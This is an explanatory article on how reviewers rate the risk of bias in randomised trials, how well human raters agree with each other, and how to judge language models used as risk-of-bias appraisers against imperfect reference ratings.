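# Can AI Systems Be Trusted to Judge the Trustworthiness of Evidence Sources?

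## How reviewers judge whether a study can be trusted

Evidence appraisal means judging how far readers can rely on a study, a paper or a website. It is most formal in medicine, where researchers rate each trial of a treatment for the risk that flaws distorted its result before they pool the trials. Software that automates these ratings first appeared in 2016, and researchers now also use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Automated ratings are hard to evaluate because trained people often rate the same trial differently. The standard a machine should meet depends largely on what human raters actually do.

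Reviewers usually judge whether a study can be trusted as part of a systematic review. They choose a question and a method in advance, search for all the research on the question, discard studies that do not qualify, and extract and appraise the results of the rest. Where they can, they then combine the results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average across studies. The appraisal affects how much readers should rely on that average. It is also used in GRADE, the usual system for rating the certainty of a whole body of evidence.

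*Risk-of-bias assessment using Cochrane's revised tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Crocker, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes a review of services that help older people stay independent at home. The search produced 40,112 records, from which 129 studies qualified. Of these, 113 had usable results, 860 in total. Two reviewers rated each result independently and then met to settle their differences. They rated 72% of the results at high risk of bias, the rest at "some concerns", and none at low risk.

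*RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) defines bias as a systematic departure from the effect that researchers would find in a large, flawless randomised trial, which assigns people to treatments by chance. Reviewers used to rate "quality", a vaguer notion that included things like whether the researchers had calculated in advance how many participants they needed. That calculation is good practice, but skipping it does not push the result in either direction. Reviewers rate the *risk* of bias because they can see the conditions that let bias in but hardly ever the bias itself.

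### One trial through RoB 2

Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, currently uses a tool called RoB 2 to assess the risk of bias in randomised trials. The tool has five domains, each covering one way bias can enter a trial: the randomisation process, deviations from the intended interventions, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. In each domain, the reviewer answers a few signalling questions, which are meant to be reasonably factual, with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. "Probably yes" counts the same as "yes". A fixed algorithm uses the answers to propose a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which the reviewer can override with a stated reason.

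In an invented trial, researchers assign 200 adults with knee pain to a 12-week exercise class or to usual care, 100 to each, and at the end ask them to score their pain from 0 to 100. The exercise group scores 8 points lower on average. The reviewer rates the risk of bias only for that 8-point difference, because another result from the same trial could carry a different risk. The reviewer also has to choose between the effect of being assigned to the class and the effect of attending it. This review, like most, looks at the effect of being assigned.

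Reviewers assess randomisation first. The order of assignment was random because a computer generated it. It also stayed concealed until each person had enrolled, since recruiters had to phone a central service and so couldn't steer a promising patient into the class. The remaining question is whether differences between the groups at the start suggest that something went wrong. They don't, because the exercise group is only two years younger on average, which chance easily produces. The algorithm therefore returns low risk. If the recruiters had known the next assignment, that alone would have made the domain high risk. Reviewers often misread the question about starting differences. *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials* (Moore, Higgins and Dwan), which draws on editors' checks of 144 Cochrane reviews and protocols, describes a team that gave a high-risk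 rating because age and two other characteristics differed at p < 0.1, even though chance commonly produces differences of that size.

In the second domain, the reviewer judges whether taking part in a trial led people to depart from the plan, for example because patients in the usual-care group felt unlucky and found an exercise class of their own. Everyone in this trial knows who is in the class, which is not a flaw by itself. The paper does not report whether such departures happened, so the reviewer answers "no information" and the algorithm returns some concerns. An answer of "probably no" would have given low risk. Crocker and colleagues often faced this choice. They found grounds for "probably no" in only four studies and answered "no information" for most of the others. The second part of the domain covers the analysis and raises no problem here, because the researchers counted everyone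 in their assigned group.

The reviewer next considers missing data. Twenty-six people never gave a final pain score, 12 from the class and 14 from usual care. For a score like this, data from 95% of participants will often be enough, but this trial has 87%, and no further analysis shows that the result would hold despite the missing scores. Whether a score is missing could certainly depend on the score itself, since someone whose knee got worse may well leave the trial. The reviewer must then judge whether this is likely. The two groups lost similar numbers of people for similar stated reasons, so the reviewer answers "probably no", which leads to a rating of "some concerns". Answering "probably yes" would lead to a rating of "high risk".

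Crocker and colleagues replaced that last judgement with cut-offs. They treated up to 5% missing as complete and more than 45% as high risk, and in between they looked at how well the losses balanced. Such thresholds make it easier for two reviewers to agree, but they don't make the reviewers more likely to be right. Moore and colleagues advise against them, and an example from *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, shows why. Of 1,000 people in a treatment group, 900 have known outcomes and 18 of those died, a rate of 2%. If 20 of the missing 100 also died, the true rate is 3.8%, nearly double, even though only a tenth of the data is missing.

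The judgement in this case depends on the fourth domain, measurement of the outcome. The pain scale is appropriate and both groups used it in the same way. But when patients report their own pain, they are the assessors, and these patients knew which treatment they had received. That knowledge could have influenced their scores, so the remaining question is whether it is likely to have done so. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), in the full guidance, *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, think influence is likely in a similar case, where patients report pain at the end of a course of acupuncture and the comparison is no treatment. On that reading, the answer is "probably yes" and the domain is high risk. Crocker and colleagues, in their own review, worried that such judgements rested more on assumption than evidence. They settled on a default that self-reporting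 patients *could* be influenced but probably were not, which gives a rating of some concerns. Had the outcome been death, knowing the treatment could hardly have changed the record, and the domain would be low risk.

Reviewers last check for selective reporting. Here the risk is low, because a public registry entry dated before anyone analysed the data lists this pain scale, the 12-week time point and the method of analysis, and the published result matches. If the researchers had used three pain scales and published only the most favourable result, the risk would be rated high.

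The overall rating is at least as bad as the worst domain, so the 8-point difference is at high risk of bias. If the reviewer had followed Crocker and colleagues on self-reported pain, three domains would be rated "some concerns" and none "high". The overall rating would then be "some concerns", unless the reviewer decided that the three together substantially lowered confidence in the result, which would make it "high" again. One answer can lead two careful reviewers with the same article and guidance to ratings a category apart, and it would be hard to say that either had made a mistake.

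RoB 1, which Cochrane introduced in 2008 and updated in 2011, left more to reviewers' judgement. It had no signalling questions or algorithm, so reviewers went straight from the article to a rating and supported it with quotations. The middle rating was "unclear" instead of "some concerns", and reviewers used it often. They could apply the tool to a whole study and add their own domains. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of 190 users in which 31% had modified the tool, so two sets of RoB 1 ratings may not measure quite the same thing. Sterne and colleagues added structure to RoB 2 partly to improve agreement between reviewers, after studies had found the old ratings only moderately reliable.

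Neither version suits studies that compare treatments without randomising participants. Reviewers can use ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies of Interventions), which dates from 2016, for those studies. According to Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* (2025), the new version adds algorithms that suggest ratings from the answers to signalling questions, similar to those in RoB 2.

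### Well designed, genuine, or from a reliable source

"Can this study be trusted?" runs together at least three questions, and a good answer to one may be worthless for another.

Risk of bias concerns whether flaws in a trial's design or conduct could make its result systematically wrong, even if the trial happened as described. Reviewers now use "trustworthiness" to mean whether the trial did happen as described, or whether its data are invented or contain a critical error. They assess this with a separate tool, INSPECT-SR. Source credibility concerns whether the record of a publisher, journal or website gives readers reason to rely on what it publishes.

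RoB 2 offers little protection against fraud. Someone who makes up a trial can get favorable answers by writing that a computer generated the allocation sequence and a central service concealed it. Under the 2019 guidance from Higgins and colleagues, reviewers should credit adequate methods as reported even when the groups look suspiciously different at the start, and record the suspicion under the question on starting differences. That question also covers groups that are too *similar* for chance, which is probably the closest the tool comes to a check for fabrication.

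Reviewers mostly leave out reputation as well. Sterne and colleagues excluded the source of funding, although it is associated with differences in trial results, because they expected it to act through the five domains rather than separately. Reputation can still affect a judgement. If a large trial by an experienced trials unit gives no details of how it randomised, the guidance allows the answer "probably yes", where an unknown team might get "no information". So the questions overlap somewhat, but doing well on one doesn't show that a machine can answer the others. It could recognise a respected journal, for example, without understanding missing data.

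### Counting agreement and errors

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of studies to which two raters give the same rating. Its weakness is that people who rate carelessly will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two raters sort 100 trials into high risk and not high risk, with these invented counts:

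| | Rater B: high | Rater B: not high |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: high** | 20 | 10 |
| **Rater A: not high** | 10 | 60 |

The two reviewers agree on 80 of the 100 trials, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each rates 30% of the trials "high". If they had assigned those ratings at random, both would have said "high" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of trials and "not high" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so expected agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

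Kappa can be low even when raters agree often, if most ratings fall in one category. If each rater had called 90 of the 100 trials high and they had still agreed on 80, expected agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be below zero. The older-people review shows that appraisals do cluster this way, which is why some researchers prefer Gwet's AC, which lopsided ratings distort less. For signalling questions, Higgins and colleagues recommend merging "yes" with "probably yes", and "no" with "probably no", before calculating agreement, so a published kappa may conceal a good deal of uncertainty.

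Sensitivity and specificity score one set of ratings against a reference standard that is assumed to be correct, usually a consensus of human reviewers, whereas measures of agreement treat the two raters as equals. Suppose rater A is that consensus and rater B is a language model. Sensitivity is the share of the consensus's high-risk trials that the model also rates high, here 20 of 30, or 67%. Specificity is the share of the remaining trials that the model also rates as not high, here 60 of 70, or 86%. The model made ten lenient errors, where it missed a high-risk trial, and ten strict ones, where it rated a trial high and the consensus did not. Kappa counts both kinds equally, but a reviewer worried about letting bad trials through would give more weight to the lenient errors.

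### What the work involves for a model and for people

To get a rating from a language model, a researcher sends it a written request, called a prompt, that typically contains the text of the trial report and instructions based on RoB 1 or RoB 2. The model replies in text, usually with a rating for each domain and a reason or supporting quotation. Older software had more fixed inputs and outputs. RobotReviewer, one of the 2016 tools that *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature* covers, takes the PDF of a trial report and returns a RoB 1 rating with the sentences that support it. People can also do part of the reading. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* describes a set-up in which a clinician picks out the relevant passages, the model gives preliminary ratings and the clinician checks them.

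A model given only the article has less information than a thorough human reviewer, who would also look for the protocol, the registry entry and the analysis plan. These documents are often missing, but they can change a study's rating. In *Applying the Risk of Bias Tool in a Systematic Review*, on asthma drugs, the reviewers found such documents for only 5 of 42 trials, and in 3 of those 5 the documents changed the rating for selective reporting.

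Human assessment is slow, though the time it takes depends heavily on the tool and the review. With RoB 1, the asthma reviewers each needed 8.7 minutes per trial. Their combined time, including the consensus discussion, was 20.5 minutes, plus 11.7 minutes to search for protocols. Another RoB 1 review took almost an hour and a half per study. The two reviewers in the *Fine-Tuned* study averaged 39.5 and 45.3 minutes per trial.

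RoB 2 took Crocker and colleagues far longer, at 358 minutes (almost six hours) of staff time per study. That included about 127 minutes for each reviewer and a 54-minute meeting between them. They describe their review as particularly challenging, and much of the time went on rating several results per study. The average per result was 47 minutes. Experience helped only modestly, as pairs who had each already assessed at least 25 of the studies still needed five and a quarter hours for the next one.

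## How often human reviewers agree, and whether their ratings track real bias

Researchers measure how often reviewers agree by having several people rate the same trial reports independently. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four raters apply RoB 2 to the main outcome of 70 randomly selected trials. Their agreement on the overall rating, measured by Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two raters), was 0.16, not far above chance. Agreement was highest on randomisation, at 0.45. It was 0.30 on selective reporting, 0.22 on missing data, and 0.04 on deviations from the intended interventions, which the raters judged for the effect of being assigned to a treatment. The confidence interval for that last figure included zero. The raters knew systematic reviews well, so inexperience doesn't explain these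 figures.

### Agreement inside a team and between teams

Published reviews report the rating that two reviewers agreed on after discussion, so disagreement between individuals would matter less if discussion removed it. Hartling, Hamm and Milne (2012), in *Validity and Inter-Rater Reliability Testing of Quality Assessment Instruments*, tested this with RoB 1. Pairs of reviewers first rated 124 trials on a wide range of subjects. They agreed well on whether a trial's sequence was properly random and only modestly on everything else. Then two reviewers at each of four research centres rated another 30 trials and reached a consensus. The consensus ratings from the four centres generally agreed with one another less than the individual ratings had. Discussion apparently settles disagreement within a pair without bringing the pair closer to other reviewers' ratings.

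In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014) found a wider gap. Two members of a six-person panel used RoB 1 to re-rate each of 109 physical therapy trials from 17 Cochrane reviews, without seeing the Cochrane ratings. For the overall rating, weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.55 between individual panel members but only 0.02 between the panel's consensus and the Cochrane reviewers.

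The panel rated only three trials as low risk, and the Cochrane authors only nine. They disagreed mostly about whether the rest were high risk or too poorly described to judge. The Cochrane authors rated 66 high and 33 unclear, while the panel rated 31 high and 74 unclear. The same disagreement appeared when the researchers rated whole meta-analyses. Of the 17, 10 were high risk based on the Cochrane authors' ratings but unclear based on the panel's.

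Some teams have done better. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, human reviewers using RoB 2 reached an agreement of 0.57 on the overall rating for 20 trials where the question was the effect of being assigned to the treatment, and their ratings matched the published Cochrane ones for 17 of them. For another 20 trials, where the question was the effect of adhering to the treatment, the reviewers and Cochrane rated every trial high risk, mostly because the reports gave so little information about adherence. Because every rating was the same, this perfect match doesn't show that the reviewers could tell high-risk trials from others.

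Agreement also depends on the mix of trials. The asthma reviewers in *Applying the Risk of Bias Tool in a Systematic Review* had an overall agreement of 0.41 with RoB 1, against 0.27 in an earlier test on children's trials that covered many conditions and treatments. They thought it helped that their 107 trials were similar, so a decision about one often applied to the next. They had also practised together and written rules for their own review.

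Agreement on a single RoB 2 domain can vary widely between teams. For missing data, kappa was 0.87 for the reviewers who did so well against Cochrane and 0.22 for Minozzi's four raters. In *Effects of traditional Chinese mind–body exercises on depressive symptoms*, a review of 30 trials, the two reviewers' initial kappa was 0.05. So a kappa for RoB 2 means little without some idea of who the raters were and what they were rating.

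### Why careful people disagree

When Hartling and colleagues went back over the disagreements in their study, they found that in most domains the two reviewers had noted much the same facts but judged them differently. The main exception was missing data, where the reviewers had often relied on different information from the same article. More careful reading would therefore remove only some of the disagreement.

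Reviewers often have to use judgement because trial reports leave out details. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) collected the RoB 1 ratings of 2,443 trials. Cochrane reviewers had rated about half of the trials "unclear" on how the random sequence was generated, and about half "unclear" on whether the next assignment was concealed. Some reviewers infer good methods from a competent-looking report, while others rate the methods "unclear". The reviewers of the mind–body trials blamed their low agreement on vague reporting.

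How readers count "unclear" ratings can greatly change a trial's score. In *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database*, Moseley, Rahman and colleagues (2019) looked at Cochrane ratings for 1,442 physical therapy trials. The average trial passed 40% of the items when "unclear" counted as a fail and 74% when it counted as a pass. RoB 2 reviewers face a similar decision when they choose between "no information" and "probably".

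Minozzi and colleagues also attribute their raters' difficulties to poor knowledge of the subject. This is plausible, since someone who has never treated the disease will struggle to say whether an extra drug counts as a departure from the plan, or whether patients who left a trial had probably got worse. The raters also struggled with new terms and the wording of RoB 2's questions. Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint in *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, citing the phrase "deviations from the intended intervention that arose because of the trial context", which comes from the domain where Minozzi's raters did worst.

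Ratings also depend on rules that each review team sets for itself. The panel that re-rated the physical therapy trials accepted sealed envelopes as adequate concealment only if the report described them as numbered, opaque, and sealed. It also rated missing data as high risk whenever more than 20% of participants dropped out. A team with a looser standard for envelopes would have produced different ratings from the same articles. The asthma reviewers had a rule about the influence of sponsors, and drug companies had funded 95% of the trials they reviewed. They rated 93 of the 107 trials high risk with the rule and 38 without it. That one rule accounted for more than half of the high-risk ratings, but a reader couldn't tell this from the ratings alone.

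In the physical therapy study, 12 of the 17 Cochrane reviews did not clearly specify which outcome their ratings referred to, so the kappa may be near zero partly because the two groups of reviewers were rating different outcomes.

### Written instructions, training and a simpler tool

Teams can raise agreement if they take the time to write guidance for their specific review. *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022) describes four raters working on a Cochrane review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis, with 16 trials and 80 results to rate. They first tried RoB 2 on five of the trials and reached a kappa of −0.15, slightly worse than chance. They then wrote a document explaining how to answer each signalling question for this disease and treatment. Using it, they reached a kappa of 0.11 on the first five trials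 and 0.42 on the other 11.

The last figure probably overstates the document's effect a little, because the raters had had more practice by the time they reached the 11 trials, and those trials may have been easier. On the first five trials, agreement rose from −0.15 to 0.11, which is progress but still poor. The calibration exercise and the document together took about 40 hours, or two and a half hours for each trial in the review. The average time per trial then fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. A large review would make up those hours, but a review of five trials might not, and a review of a different disease would need a new document.

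Training can have an even larger effect. Moseley and colleagues cite a test in which inexperienced RoB 1 raters with minimal training had kappas between 0.00 and 0.38, and standardised training raised them to between 0.93 and 1.00. Agreement that close suggests that the trainees had learned the same interpretation of the tool, but another team's trainees might learn a different one. In the physical therapy study, the panel had trained together on 10 trials and met regularly to compare ratings, yet its ratings were still far from those of the Cochrane authors.

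Wang and colleagues concluded that RoB 2 itself was the problem, because its designers had sacrificed simplicity for rigour. Their alternative, ROBUST-RCT, has six core items and splits each into two steps. The reviewer first records what happened, such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting, by choosing definitely yes, probably yes, probably no or definitely no. The reviewer then judges how much risk of bias this creates, again on four levels and with no "unclear" option. For five of the six items, a junior reviewer can do the first step and leave the second to someone more experienced. The split shows whether two reviewers disagree about the facts or about the risk of bias those facts create.

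The developers chose items partly on whether trial reports usually contain the necessary information and whether a non-expert can judge them easily. They also watched 15 junior reviewers use drafts of the tool. Four of the first five got an item on intention-to-treat analysis (analysing all participants in the groups they were assigned to) wrong, so the panel removed it from the core items and covered part of the problem in the item on missing data. The panel also made the question about whether the two groups received similar additional treatments optional, because it thought the question was too complex for many junior reviewers. These changes are sensible ways to make the tool easier to use, but some of the agreement between reviewers comes from leaving out hard questions, and an imbalance in additional treatments can distort a result whether or not a junior reviewer can spot it.

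*Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) mainly aimed to compare AI ratings with human ones, but it also provides the first figure for human agreement on ROBUST-RCT. Three medical students rated nine drug trials and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49 (confidence interval 0.30 to 0.68). This is much higher than the 0.16 for RoB 2, but the two numbers measure different things. The students' figure pools 54 item ratings, whereas the 0.16 is for the overall rating, where a disagreement in any one domain can be enough to separate two raters. The students also used fixed percentages to rate missing data, so that item required little judgment. Nine trials are too few to show whether ROBUST-RCT, the simpler tool, is more reliable, but the result is encouraging for raters with so little experience.

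### Do trials with worse ratings report larger effects?

The ratings are worth this effort only if they are related to actual bias. Researchers can't check this directly because nobody knows a treatment's true effect. Instead, they compare trials within the same meta-analysis, which study roughly the same treatment, to see whether those with a particular flaw report larger benefits than those without it. They then average the difference over many meta-analyses. This is called meta-epidemiology.

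The usual measure is a ratio of odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome in the treatment group with the odds in the control group, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. Suppose the trials with good concealment give an odds ratio of 0.80 and the others give 0.73. The ratio of odds ratios is then 0.73 / 0.80, or about 0.91, and researchers would say the second group's result exaggerates the benefit by about 9%.

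Savović and colleagues compared trials at high or unclear risk of bias with those at low risk in 228 Cochrane meta-analyses, using the reviews' published ratings. Trials at high or unclear risk exaggerated the benefit by an average of 9% for the random sequence, 8% for concealment and 13% for blinding. Blinding means keeping patients, staff or assessors unaware of who received which treatment. For missing data the figure was 2%, and no difference was well within the interval.

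The flaws tend to occur together, so the researchers also adjusted each estimate for the other domains. The estimate for blinding barely changed, at 12%, but the two for randomisation fell to 5% and 4%, with intervals that now included the possibility of no exaggeration. A lack of blinding also seemed to exaggerate results more in trials that were poorly randomised.

These results only partly support the tool. Cochrane reviewers had rated only 3% of trials high risk for the random sequence and 6% for concealment, so the "high or unclear" group consisted mainly of trials whose reports gave too little detail. When Savović and colleagues moved the unclear trials into the low-risk group, only the blinding rating was still clearly associated with exaggerated effects. For randomisation, the study mostly shows that trials that describe their methods poorly report slightly larger benefits. It provides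 little evidence about trials that reviewers judged to be flawed, because there were so few of them.

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, found no average effect of blinding patients, staff or outcome assessors. Until then, blinding had looked like the best-supported domain. The researchers read the reports of 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses and wrote to some of the trialists to work out whether each group had known the treatment, rather than relying on reviewers' ratings. Where assessors made subjective judgements, the ratio was 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.18. A lack of blinding ought to matter more for more subjective outcomes, but the estimates moved slightly in the opposite direction. A later, unplanned analysis of the same data did find that trials without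 adequate concealment exaggerated effects by about 10%.

When patients reported their own outcomes, as in the knee-pain example, the ratio was 0.91, but the interval ran from 0.61 to 1.34, which is compatible with a large exaggeration, none, or an effect in the other direction. The result is weak evidence that blinding is unimportant, and Moustgaard and colleagues recommended that trialists keep blinding until someone repeats the study. They also point out that trials without blinding usually have other weaknesses, which should make blinding look more important than it is, so the null result is harder to dismiss.

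A better comparison is possible for outcome assessors, because some trials have two assessors judge the same patients, one who knows the treatment and one who doesn't. Nothing else differs between the two sets of results. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected trials of this kind. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of blinding and pooled three that used within-trial comparisons of assessors, covering 83 trials. The pooled ratio was 0.86 (interval 0.81 to 0.92), so assessors who know the treatment probably exaggerate its benefits. This design avoids the main problem with comparing one trial with another, so it deserves more weight than MetaBLIND on the question of assessors.

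The evidence on blinding patients is weaker. Pitre and colleagues found a ratio of 0.85 across four studies, but these compared different trials with one another, and they had low certainty in the result. They rated nearly all of the 47 studies at high or probably high risk of bias, mainly because few had adjusted for concealment. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, which drew on 224 dental and oral health trials, also found larger effects, by 0.19 on a standardised scale, in trials that blinded neither patients nor assessors. Wang (2024), in the doctoral thesis that includes the development of ROBUST-RCT, surveyed the whole literature and judged that there was compelling evidence that poor randomisation and unblinded patients and assessors lead to overestimates. Given MetaBLIND, "compelling" seems too strong for patients, though it is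 reasonable for assessors.

The overall rating, which is the one most readers look at, has less support. The early test on children's trials found an average effect size of 0.52 in trials at high or unclear risk and 0.23 in those at low risk. But it compared trials of very different treatments, so the treatments could explain the gap. Hartling and colleagues found no significant difference among their 154 trials, only one of which was rated low risk overall. The asthma reviewers had no low-risk trials and found no important pattern. Researchers have little to compare when a tool rates nearly every trial as high or unclear risk. None of this work used RoB 2 ratings, so the support for RoB 2 comes from research on RoB 1 and on individual flaws.

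### Agreement and accuracy

Poor agreement can hide a real link between ratings and bias. Suppose half of all trials have a flaw that exaggerates their results by 15%, a true ratio of 0.85. If reviewers misclassify one trial in five in each direction, 80% of the trials they rate high risk will have the flaw, as will 20% of those they rate low risk. On the logarithmic scale researchers use for this, the difference between the groups shrinks to 60% of its real size. The observed ratio is then 0.85 to the power of 0.6, or about 0.91, so the exaggeration appears to be only 9%. Savović and colleagues suspect that something like this affected their results, which were slightly smaller than those of an earlier study that used ratings by trained methodologists.

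Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better ratings. The table shows the kappas from Armijo-Olivo and colleagues alongside the unadjusted average exaggeration that Savović and colleagues found for the same RoB 1 domains.

| Domain | κ within the panel | κ between panel and Cochrane authors | Average exaggeration at high or unclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | 0.71 | 0.62 | 9% |
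| Concealment | 0.79 | 0.30 | 8% |
| Blinding (two items in the panel study) | 0.56 and 0.54 | 0.15 and 0.41 | 13% |
| Missing data | 0.71 | 0.24 | 2%, compatible with none |

The panel agreed more on missing data than on blinding, but of the two, only the blinding ratings were associated with exaggerated results. The 20% rule probably explains much of the panel's high agreement on missing data. Savović and colleagues could not test that rule because the Cochrane reviewers in their sample used varied criteria, but nothing in their results suggests that reviewers learn much about whether a trial's result is exaggerated by applying the rule.

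## Possible standards for an AI appraiser and what each would prove

Cochrane's head of editorial policy, Flemyng (2026), writes in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* that there is no agreement on what counts as "good enough" for AI tools in systematic reviews. Six standards are plausible for an AI appraiser, and a model could meet some while failing others.

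| Standard | What a pass would show | How a poor appraiser could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with published ratings as often as people do | The model rates trials much as reviewers do | It repeats reviewers' mistakes or has seen the ratings before |
| Agree with a trained panel | It can apply one explicit reading of the tool | The panel's rules are themselves poor |
| Answer signalling questions correctly | It reads trial reports accurately | It gets the facts right and judges them badly |
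| Catch sources known to be bad | It notices some serious problems | It flags everything or recognises famous cases |
| Keep lenient errors under a limit | Few flawed trials get through | It rates nearly every trial high risk |
| Leave the review's conclusion unchanged | Its errors did no harm in that review | The conclusion never depended on the ratings |

### Agreement with published ratings

Published ratings are the cheapest reference standard, because researchers can copy them from finished reviews instead of paying experts to rate the trials again. In February 2024 a Freiburg team did this for 100 trials with Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reached a kappa of 0.22 against the ratings in Cochrane reviews. In *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, a letter to the journal that published the test, Sahu (2026) objected that this figure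 is hard to interpret. Reviewers disagree with each other so much that a low kappa could mean either that the model rated badly or that the reference standard was noisy.

The Freiburg team (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2026) replied in *Response to: Five methodological considerations* that their article had already discussed this limitation and that Cochrane's ratings were the best external reference they could feasibly use. They had also tried two other prompts and a newer model, Claude 3, but agreement was not consistently strong. They advised readers not to put much weight on any single kappa.

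Neither letter works out how far a noisy reference lowers kappa, but a simple model gives an idea. Suppose that half of the trials are flawed and half are sound, and that two raters judge each trial correctly with probabilities *a* and *b*, whichever kind it is. They agree when both are right, which happens with probability *ab*, or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Each rater calls half of the trials flawed, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5. Kappa is then:

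κ = [*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) − 0.5] / 0.5 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

This assumes that the two raters' errors are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake on a trial doesn't change the chance that the other makes one. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* gives a more general formula for two equally accurate raters, which reduces to the same result when the categories are balanced.

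Two people who are each right 80% of the time therefore reach a kappa of 0.36 with each other. A model that is right 90% of the time reaches 0.48 against one of them, and a perfect model reaches 0.60. A model can therefore agree with a person more than two people agree with each other. In this simple case, the upper limit on the model's kappa is the square root of the kappa between the two people.

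*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) comes to a similar conclusion about essay-grading software. Uto simulated 1,000 essays with known true scores and two graders who made random errors. The noisiest graders agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.48, while a scorer that always gave the true score reached 0.80 against their average. Software that made errors as large as a single grader's would reach about 0.56, which is a sensible target for replacing one of two graders but still leaves much room for improvement.

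By this formula, Claude 2's kappa of 0.22 could come from a model that is better than the reviewers or from one that is much worse. If reviewers are as inconsistent as Minozzi's four raters, with a kappa of 0.16, each is right about 70% of the time, and Claude 2 would have to be right about 78% of the time to reach 0.22 against them. If reviewers are as consistent as the best team described earlier, with a kappa of 0.57, they are right about 88% of the time and Claude 2 only about 65%. These percentages are rough, because RoB 2 has three ratings and reviewers don't use them equally often, but both cases remain possible.

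### When a model shares the reviewers' errors

The model's errors are probably not independent of the reviewers' errors, because the model and the reviewers read the same vague trial reports, and the model's training text may include published reviews.

Suppose a reviewer and a model each misjudge 20 of 100 balanced trials. If their errors are independent, they agree on about 68 trials and kappa is 0.36. If 15 of the 20 errors are the same, they disagree on only 10 trials and kappa rises to 0.80, although the model is no more accurate. The ceiling of 0.60 then no longer holds, and a score above it should make a tester suspect that the model shares the reviewer's errors.

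Medical tests have the same problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which the reference test detects only half of the people who are ill. A new test that detects 80% of them appears to detect 80% if its errors are independent of the reference test's. If the two tests tend to miss the same people, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%, because only the people the reference test caught count as ill, and the new test is more likely to detect those people too. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a range of imperfect references and found that they can make a classifier look better or worse than it is. Even a classifier no better than a coin toss could score fairly well on one popular measure.

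A model may also agree with published ratings because it saw them in training. The journal Research Synthesis Methods requires authors who evaluate AI tools to disclose any risk that the test data were in the model's training data, and to estimate performance on data that probably were not. For risk-of-bias ratings, they can do this by testing on reviews published after the model's training ended.

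Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that judged the same material and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. At that correlation, the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that they agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Neither paper tested risk-of-bias ratings, but their findings are good reasons not to treat a consensus of models as a reference standard.

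### Agreement with a trained panel

Sahu's remedy for noisy published ratings is a panel of experts who agree on a protocol and try it out before they start. The choice of reference can change how well a model appears to perform. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) tested o3, an OpenAI model, on 50 trials in April and May 2025. Three of the researchers rated the trials without seeing the published ratings and settled their differences by discussion. For the overall rating, o3 reached a kappa of 0.23 against this panel and 0.14 against the published ratings, though the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the gap could be chance. The kappa between the panel and the published ratings was 0.36.

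At the pace of Crocker and colleagues, a panel would need about 600 hours of staff time to assess 100 trials, although their review was unusually demanding. A panel that has trained together may also have learned only to agree on its own rules, as the physical therapy study showed. Matching the panel shows that a model can follow those rules, which is useful to a team that wants to adopt them.

Sahu also argues that the model and the people should work from the same documents. Claude 2 received each article with a shortened protocol or registry entry where one was available, because it struggled with very long protocols. Cochrane reviewers could read the complete documents and write to the trialists. Testing the model and the reviewers on the same information is a fairer test of the model's ability, but a review team will care more about how well the model works with the documents they would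 give it. A good test would report both results.

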